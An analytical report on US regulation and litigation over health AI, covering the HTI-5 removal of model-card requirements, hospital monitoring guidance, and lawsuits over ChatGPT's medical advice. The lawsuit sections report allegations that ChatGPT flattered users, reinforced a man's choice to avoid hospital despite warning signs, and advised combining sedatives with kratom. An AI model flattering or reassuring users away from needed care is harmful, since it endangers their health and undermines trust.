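If certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the rule required its maker to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
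- its training data
- how the maker validated it and how well it performed
- the plan for maintaining and monitoring it

The maker also had to manage the tool's risks. The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include a language model that supports clinical decisions. But makers of record software had to provide these details only for tools they supplied themselves, so a hospital that added a start-up's chatbot might not get them.

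ONC has now adopted its proposal to remove both duties. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* describes ONC's proposal to remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes only 14. ONC therefore abandoned more than half of the planned removals but still dropped the model card.

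ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the cards were meant for the staff who buy and oversee software, not for doctors treating patients.

The commenters have the better argument. A model card can be useful even if a purchasing committee reads it only once or twice, so low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the cards lack value. The exclusion for clinical decision support also exempts many of these tools from FDA review. The nondiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and other providers, not to software makers as such, and it does not cover general accuracy.

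From 28 December, hospitals will have to get this information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### What it would measure each month

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, because both the models and the data they receive can change. They suggest comparing outputs with known answers, tracking results on a dashboard and agreeing with suppliers on how to report updates and faults. They do not specify sample sizes or pass marks, so the hospital would have to choose its own. The figures in this table are illustrative:

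| Monthly check | Result that would require action |
|---|---|
| Compare 100 random answers with the record | Five or more factual errors |
| Compare 100 answers about allergies and blood thinners with the record | Any error that could seriously harm a patient |
| Repeat the 300 test questions | Accuracy below 97%, or any missed severe allergy |
| Compare error rates between groups of patients | A gap of more than three percentage points |
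| Count how often clinicians open the linked passages | Fewer than one answer in five |

The second check is needed because a small random sample will usually miss a rare error. Suppose the chatbot answers 20,000 questions a month and one answer in 1,000, or about 20 a month, is dangerously wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 random answers each month has a 90% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones that month (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). After a year of such reviews, the chance of having seen none is still 30%, although the chatbot has given about 240 dangerous answers.

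The hospital would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the month's 20 dangerous answers. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours. Choosing the sample more carefully takes much less time. If 15 of the 20 dangerous answers come from 1,000 questions about allergies and blood thinners, a random sample of 100 answers to those questions would include at least one dangerous answer almost 80% of the time. This works only if the hospital has guessed correctly where the dangerous errors are.

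### When it would switch the chatbot off

The guidance does not specify when a hospital should stop using a tool. This is a serious omission, because staff who depend on a chatbot will be reluctant to give it up. The committee should set those conditions before launch.

If an answer contains another patient's information, the hospital should switch the chatbot off immediately, because the disclosure may be a HIPAA breach. If a wrong answer contributes to serious harm, the hospital should suspend the chatbot at least until it knows whether the error can recur. If the model is updated without notice, the hospital should return to the previous version until the new one passes the 300 questions. For less serious problems, the hospital could block only certain subjects. For example, if the chatbot misses an allergy in the monthly test, the hospital might block allergy questions while the supplier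 investigates.

Someone on duty at night must have the authority to switch the chatbot off. Clinicians also need to remain able to search the record without it, or switching it off could itself cause harm.

### Confidential reporting of safety events

The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to treat AI errors, including near misses, like other patient safety events. If a nurse notices that a chatbot missed a penicillin allergy before anyone gives the drug, the hospital would record the event internally. It could then send a version without names to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports in confidence. If the chatbot is a medical device, the hospital should also use the FDA's reporting system. CHAI was also planning a registry for health AI.

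Pooled reports can reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. If 50 hospitals use the same chatbot and each notices one missed allergy a year, each may blame bad luck, but the 50 reports together suggest a fault in the product. Confidentiality makes hospitals more willing to report.

However, reporting is voluntary, and the Joint Commission and CHAI present this partly as a way to avoid "stifling regulatory burden". Patients and future buyers may never learn which product failed. A Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance shows what outsiders can learn from records of this kind. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that human review raised the approval rate to 84%. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers. The public learned of this only because the Electronic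 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### Playbooks, certification and local testing

In June 2026 CHAI released playbooks that turn the guidance into more detailed procedures, and the Joint Commission launched a certification a week later, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks cover topics such as oversight committees, risk assessments and supplier management. Certification is voluntary, and hospitals can apply even if another body accredits them (MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*).

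The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the program assesses how an organization governs AI, not individual products or uses. A certified hospital could therefore still have a chatbot that misses allergies, though certification should mean that the hospital has a process for detecting such errors. A hospital that lost its certification would lose some prestige but keep its Medicare payments.

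The best-known figures on local testing predate the guidance. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals reported this themselves, and the survey did not measure how good the tests were. Testing has probably become more common since, but a hospital that can check a sepsis score may still not know how to check a chatbot's free-text answers.

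### Cost and industry influence

The program in the table would require about 17 hours a month just to check the 200 sampled answers, and a hospital may use dozens of AI tools. That is a lot of work for a rural hospital with few technical staff. In the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test their models locally.

CHAI says the guidance is for hospitals at any level of resources, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* (2025). The guidance lets small hospitals use existing committees, check low-risk tools less often and have suppliers do some of the monitoring. Supplier monitoring saves the most work, but it lets suppliers judge their own products. Small hospitals might do better to share a test set and a few trained reviewers.

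Critics also worry about the technology companies among CHAI's members. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected to CHAI's plan for a network of laboratories to test health AI, because CHAI's members might judge their competitors' products. CHAI responded with draft rules that would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest, which helps but does not remove the conflicts.

Critics can point out that the guidance recommends CHAI's own model card and the Joint Commission's own framework for health data, and that it places nearly all the work on hospitals. WHO, by contrast, assigned separate duties to developers, and many hospital and clinician groups have asked the FDA to do the same. An innocent explanation for the focus on hospitals is that the Joint Commission accredits them and has no authority over software companies. But a hospital can only ask a supplier for its test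 results, and after 28 December even the makers of certified record software will have no duty under the certification program to provide them.

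## Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

The Joint Commission's guidance does not protect people who ask ChatGPT about their symptoms at home. If they are harmed by following bad advice, their main remedy in the United States is a lawsuit. In 2026, several people or their families sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. The lawsuits rely mostly on older law about defective products, negligence and practicing medicine without a license, and courts have not yet decided how much of it applies to a chatbot.

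### What Scott Winters alleges

Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI*, dated 21 July 2026, is the most detailed account of a case over ChatGPT's medical advice. No court has tested its allegations.

Winters is a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024, he began using ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, its reply included advice to consult a health care provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, ChatGPT offered a treatment plan, and in March it set out daily doses of two supplements. His lawyers say that ChatGPT advised him to see a professional less often the more he used it.

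| Date in 2025 | Alleged events |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Winters felt dizzy at home and typed in his blood pressure. ChatGPT ruled out several illnesses and called his vital signs normal. |
| 8 June | Dizziness forced him to stop a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT told him to take it easy, and he began spending most of his time in a recliner. |
| Next two days | ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It said he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. |
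| 10 June | He became too dizzy to walk back from the bathroom. ChatGPT used a photograph of the room to guide him to his chair and did not tell him to seek urgent care. |
| 13 July | Hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", he called an ambulance. Doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs. |

Members of his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital. When he told ChatGPT this, it allegedly called his choice to recover at home "incredibly brave". It also told him that God "did not design your body to endlessly fail". His doctors thought the clots had developed because he moved so little. For several weeks afterwards he needed help to stand, eat and dress, and he says he lost his career and his home.

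OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a health care provider, according to a CBS News story reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026).

### The eight claims

Winters is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco under California law.

| Claim | What Winters has to prove |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design was a substantial factor in his injury |
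| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not adequately warn of a risk that was known or knowable, and this contributed to the injury |
| Negligent design | OpenAI owed him a duty of care, and a reasonable company would have designed ChatGPT differently |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonable company would have given a better warning |
| Negligence based on licensing laws | OpenAI broke a law meant to protect people like him from this kind of harm |
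| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice cost him money or property |
| Negligent undertaking (Altman only) | Altman personally took charge of safety work and did it carelessly, which increased the danger |
| Invasion of privacy under the state constitution | OpenAI seriously invaded a protected interest, here his freedom to form his own thoughts and decisions |

California has two tests for a defective design under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters's lawyers rely on both tests. They object to ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its human manner, and its tendency to agree with users and prolong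 conversations.

They argue that a safer design was available because OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The comparison is weak, since a request for lyrics is much easier to recognize than a blood clot described over several weeks. OpenAI's later improvements may be better evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a model that drew on work by more than 260 physicians and had 71% fewer factual problems on health questions. California generally bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence but allows it in strict liability cases. Winters would still have to show that OpenAI could have made similar improvements by mid-2025.

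For the negligence claim, Winters's lawyers emphasize OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. They allege that Altman brought the release forward to beat a competitor and cut months of safety testing to days. If true, this would look bad to a jury and could support punitive damages. Winters would also have to connect the missing tests to the advice he received more than a year later.

Under the unfair competition claim, a court can order OpenAI to return money and change its practices, but it cannot award Winters compensation for his injuries. He bought a subscription in June 2025, which gives him at least a small financial loss.

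Some passages in the complaint do not fit his case. For example, one paragraph states that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions, and several claims cite a statute on damages for people who have died. His lawyers can amend these passages, but they will need an argument about what people expect when they ask a chatbot about dizziness.

### The request to halt ChatGPT Health

Winters also wants the court to make OpenAI stop offering health products, including ChatGPT Health, directly to consumers until independent auditors find them safe. WHO has also called for independent audits, but a court order would be enforceable.

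The link to his injury is weak. He had used ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after his emergency. His lawyers say ChatGPT Health is built on GPT-4o's architecture, and they cite the triage test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. But that test used a newer model, and its figure for missed emergencies is disputed. The complaint also does not specify how safe a product must be to pass the audit.

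Other parts of the request could fail or backfire. Winters wants ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, which would also block sound advice. He wants conversations to end automatically when someone needs immediate care, but the software would first have to detect the emergency, which it allegedly failed to do. He also asks the court to order GPT-4o destroyed or bar OpenAI from offering it. OpenAI has already retired the model, and destroying it would prevent experts in other lawsuits from testing it.

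### The Nelson and Rosenthal suits

The parents of Sam Nelson sued over ChatGPT advice that they say killed him. Ten weeks later, Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026) nonetheless presented Winters as the first case of its kind.

PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) summarizes the complaint of 12 May 2026 by the parents of Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. When Nelson asked about combining drugs in April 2024, ChatGPT refused to help. After OpenAI introduced GPT-4o the next month, ChatGPT allegedly began giving him personalized advice, even though its memory recorded that he had a severe drug problem. On 31 May 2025 he felt sick after taking a large amount of kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. ChatGPT suggested Xanax, a sedative, for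 the nausea, although it had said earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives is "how people stop breathing". Nelson died from a combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026) that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that the company had since improved how the product responds in sensitive situations. Retiring GPT-4o reduces the need for a court order against that model, but it is not a defence to a claim for harm the model has already caused.

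Nelson's parents had already accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and asked for a pause on ChatGPT Health. Seven of Winters's eight claims match theirs, and the parents' other two claims concern Nelson's death. Winters's only new claim is for invasion of privacy, on the theory that manipulating a person's thinking violates their privacy. This claim seems the hardest to win, because Winters chose to share his information and ask for advice.

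The facts of the Winters case may matter more than this new theory. He had an ordinary illness and was not trying to get high, so a jury may find it harder to blame him. He also survived, so he can testify about what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to see a doctor.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, sued in October 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it in 2025. Unlike Winters, he apparently had a doctor's advice and rejected it, which makes causation harder to prove.

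### Unlicensed practice and the date of AB 489

California has long prohibited people from diagnosing or treating patients without a medical licence. The ban does not itself let patients sue for damages, so Winters and Nelson's parents use it to support a negligence claim. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the injured person belongs to the group the law protects. OpenAI could still try to show that it took reasonable care.

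OpenAI can also argue that supplying software is not practising medicine. If a company practises medicine whenever its software gives personal advice about an illness, the ban could cover almost every general-purpose chatbot. The allegation is strongest where ChatGPT named a diagnosis and set doses for one person, as it allegedly did for Winters.

Location is another problem, because states generally regulate medicine where the patient is. The complaint describes Winters as a Florida resident who most recently led a church in North Carolina, so OpenAI could argue that California's licensing law was not meant to protect him. Rosenthal, who lives in Washington, may face the same objection. Nelson's parents probably do not, because he died in California.

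Both suits also cite AB 489, California's ban on AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed person. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after Nelson had died and Winters had fallen ill. California courts presume that a new law does not apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and AB 489 does not state such an intent. The plaintiffs could argue that the law only clarified existing restrictions on medical titles, but this would be difficult because legislators passed it partly because it was unclear whether those restrictions covered AI.

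AB 489 therefore probably cannot support damages for what happened in 2025, though it could support an order against OpenAI's current products, but only with evidence that they break the law now. Winters might struggle even without the timing problem, because his lawyers point to ChatGPT's confident tone and use of his history but do not quote it claiming to be a doctor.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a more recent suit, in which the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. This suit may avoid the problem of timing, because AB 489 was already in force if the conversations took place after 1 January.

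### Is ChatGPT's advice a product?

Strict liability normally applies to products. If a court treats ChatGPT as a service or a source of information, Winters loses his first two claims and has to prove carelessness.

OpenAI's best precedent is a 1991 federal appeals court decision about two people who became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. Applying California law, the court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Like the book, ChatGPT supplies text, but it asked Winters questions, remembered his answers and wrote advice for him alone, whereas a book gives every reader the same text.

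The main ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking to characters on Character.AI. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of his mother's claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The mother's lawyers nevertheless announced in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the language model was a product, while Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the question as still open.

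That distinction explains why Winters's lawyers write so much about memory and flattery. A claim that ChatGPT was wrong about his groin concerns what it said, while a claim that OpenAI built it to agree with users, so that it reinforced his decision to stay at home, concerns its design. The two are hard to separate because a language model's design affects its answers only by changing the words it produces.

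The *Garcia* ruling does not bind California courts, and it decided only that the claims could continue. ArentFox Schiff reports that Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence. A Los Angeles County Superior Court judge was less receptive to strict liability in the *Social Media Cases* (2023), rejecting product liability claims against social media companies but allowing negligence claims to continue. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases did the same, Winters would keep most of his case.

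### Free speech and Section 230

OpenAI may argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, or at least people's right to receive them. Judge Conway said in *Garcia* that she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the chatbot's maker could raise the argument again with more evidence.

Even if the answers are speech, OpenAI could still be liable. Doctors' advice is also speech, but they are liable for malpractice because they owe a duty to each patient. Publishers usually owe no such duty to their readers. The argument may therefore depend on whether ChatGPT's relationship with Winters was closer to a doctor's or a publisher's. Personalized diagnoses and doses favor Winters, while general explanations of an illness would favor OpenAI.

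Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, online services are not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law protects a forum when a user posts dangerous medical advice. It seems a poor fit for ChatGPT, which composes its own replies, and its two main drafters have said that it does not cover generative AI. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on text written by other people, but the law does not protect a company that helped create the harmful content. Turning training data into a recovery plan for one man looks like creating content.

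OpenAI has nonetheless raised Section 230 as a defence in the lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Garcia* ruling offers little guidance on Section 230 because Character.AI sought dismissal under the First Amendment, although ArentFox Schiff writes that the ruling rejected the Section 230 defence.

### Causation and other people's advice

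Winters must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his injury, though it need not have been the only one. His lawyers say it contributed by encouraging him to stay in the recliner, where the clots formed, and by discouraging him from seeing a doctor who might have found them.

The medical records complicate the first explanation, because his doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the first clots may have formed before ChatGPT recommended rest, and the stronger argument is that ChatGPT delayed his treatment. But an emergency crew had examined him on 8 June and found him stable, so OpenAI can argue that trained professionals missed the problem too. Medical experts would have to estimate when a scan would have revealed the clots, and whether treatment then would have prevented the emergency.

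OpenAI will also point out that Winters ignored people who told him to go to hospital. His wife is a registered nurse, which makes this harder to explain. He can reply that ChatGPT helped persuade him to ignore them, and the conversation logs should show whether it did. The logs allegedly also show that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he didn't need a doctor, which suggests that he might have gone if it had answered differently.

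If Winters was partly at fault, California law would reduce his compensation but not necessarily eliminate it. For example, if a jury set his losses at $2 million and found him 40% responsible, he would receive $1.2 million. Nelson's parents would probably face a similar argument because their son chose to take drugs.

According to PPC Land, a California law in force since January 2026 stops AI companies such as OpenAI from arguing that their system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and blame the user. A court would have to decide whether the law applies to events in 2025, but this matters less than it does for AB 489, because companies are already responsible for their design decisions under general negligence law.

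### How much does a disclaimer protect OpenAI?

ChatGPT carried a small label stating that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI can cite the label as a warning and argue that anyone who relied on ChatGPT alone ignored it. In the Raine case, OpenAI has also argued that the boy broke its terms of use.

The label did not warn that ChatGPT might discourage people from seeking care. ChatGPT's replies may also have weakened the label's effect. In 1973 the California Supreme Court accepted that a drug company could cancel out its printed warnings by promoting a drug too heavily. Winters could make a similar argument, since a general caution about mistakes is less persuasive than repeated assurances about his own symptoms.

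Even a good warning would not defeat every claim, because a company generally cannot use its terms to avoid strict liability to a consumer for a dangerous design. In failure-to-warn claims, Winters has to show that a better warning would have made a difference. He disregarded both a nurse and his congregation, so he may have trouble persuading a jury that he would have obeyed a notice on a screen. He could more plausibly argue that he would have followed a direct instruction from ChatGPT to call an ambulance, because by then he trusted it more than he trusted them.

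In October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid users from seeking personalized medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The change came too late for these cases. It may help OpenAI in future ones, but a jury could doubt a ban that the company does not enforce, especially since OpenAI now invites users to connect their medical records.

### The coordinated cases and the states

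San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists twelve California suits against OpenAI that a judge granted a request to coordinate in February 2026. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions and the exchange of evidence. OpenAI supported it, while the Raine family and a bank suing in another case opposed it. ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters has joined the coordinated cases.

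The order is procedural and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. According to Mondaq, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in the Raine case, and courts generally had not adopted a broad theory of liability for chatbots. Many of the coordinated suits are about suicide or delusions. A ruling that GPT-4o is a product would help Winters too, but each plaintiff will still need separate evidence of causation.

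Courts may rule sooner on consumer protection claims brought by state governments. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, with dangerous medical advice as one example. An attorney general can often win penalties by proving that a company misled the public, without proving what caused one person's illness, but the penalties do not necessarily go to injured users.

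### When a doctor relies on a chatbot

If a doctor uses the chatbot, the patient's most obvious claim is against the doctor. That claim depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have, and following the chatbot's advice is not in itself a defence.

Suppose a chatbot advises a doctor on the dose of a blood thinner. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen set out the possible results in *JAMA* in 2019, before ChatGPT existed:

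| Chatbot's advice | Doctor's choice | Likely result if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | Follows it | No liability, even if the dose was wrong for this patient |
| The standard dose | Gives an unusual dose | Liability |
| An unusual dose | Follows it | Liability |
| An unusual dose | Gives the standard dose | No liability, even if the chatbot was right |

The safest legal course for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm ordinary practice, which discourages them from following its advice when that advice is better. But the standard of care can change. If most specialists come to rely on a well-tested tool, a doctor who refuses to consult it could eventually be found negligent.

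Juries may not follow the table exactly. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this with about 2,000 US adults in 2021. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care faced less blame than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. A record of the AI's output can therefore help or hurt a doctor, depending on whether the AI was right.

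Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed more than 800 court cases involving software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Few of the cases concerned modern AI, so the article's conclusions are partly predictions. Mello and Guha found that patients often struggled with product claims because courts expected them to identify a specific design flaw and a reasonable alternative. Identifying these will be harder for a language model, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers. Patients may therefore mainly sue doctors and hospitals, even when the developer could most easily have prevented the error.

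### Hospitals and their contracts

A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself if, for example, it buys a chatbot without testing it, fails to train staff or ignores reports of errors. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance could become evidence of what a careful hospital does. ArentFox Schiff advises hospitals to expect claims if their clinicians "rubber stamp" a chatbot's assessments.

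Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals decide how closely to supervise a tool based on how likely it is to err, whether someone will notice the error in time, how badly the error could hurt a patient, and how likely the patient is to win compensation. A chatbot that drafts appointment letters needs much less supervision than one that recommends doses, especially if doctors have only seconds to check each dose.

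The purchase contract between the hospital and the developer determines who ultimately pays. A developer may disclaim responsibility for wrong answers, cap its liability, or require the hospital to cover any claims against it. If a patient wins $1 million from a hospital because of a chatbot's error, and the contract caps the developer's contribution at one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital or its insurer would have to pay the other $900,000. The patient can still sue the developer because they did not sign the contract, but the developer may then demand reimbursement from the hospital.

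Mello and Guha urge hospitals to negotiate these clauses so that developers pay for errors the hospital could not have prevented. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's standard terms online cannot negotiate them. Developers reply that they cannot control how doctors use their products. That is a fair reason to make a hospital pay when it misuses a chatbot, but a poor one when the model gives the wrong dose in ordinary use.

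The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shift more responsibility to professionals by protecting developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models. To qualify, developers would have to publish specified information about the models. This information would help doctors, but it would not let them check every answer.

### Shared liability and no-fault compensation

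Legal scholars have proposed ways to compensate patients without a long dispute over which company made the mistake. In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck suggested treating the companies behind an autonomous machine as a common enterprise, so that they would share liability for an unexplained failure even if nobody could identify the faulty part. Vladeck was writing about driverless cars, but the idea suits a hospital chatbot that one company builds on another's model. The companies could settle their shares after the patient is compensated.

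It would help Winters less. OpenAI made both the model and the product he used, so he already knows whom to sue. His difficulty is in proving that the product was defective and that the defect is connected to his illness.

In 2021 George Maliha, Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh discussed a no-fault system for medical AI, along with insurance and changes to the standard of care. The usual model is the US vaccine injury program. A tax on each dose finances its fund, and people who develop certain listed injuries soon after vaccination do not have to prove that the vaccine caused them. An annual levy of 10 cents on each of the 230 million people who reportedly use ChatGPT for health questions every week would raise $23 million a year.

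The fund would have difficulty deciding which injuries to pay for. Harm from bad advice can be almost any illness that went untreated, so it lacks the recognizable pattern of a severe allergic reaction within hours of a vaccination. Administrators would have to read each conversation and estimate what the person would have done without the advice, the same question that makes lawsuits slow. The fund could limit automatic payments to clear cases, such as a chatbot telling someone with textbook stroke symptoms to stay at home. People with complicated histories like Winters's would still have to argue about causation.

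If a compensation fund charged higher levies to companies with worse safety records, they would still have an incentive to improve, but only if they had to hand over their conversation logs. Patients might have to give up the right to sue in exchange for quicker payment. Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, but they can force a company to disclose internal documents that a fund might never request, such as those on how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.
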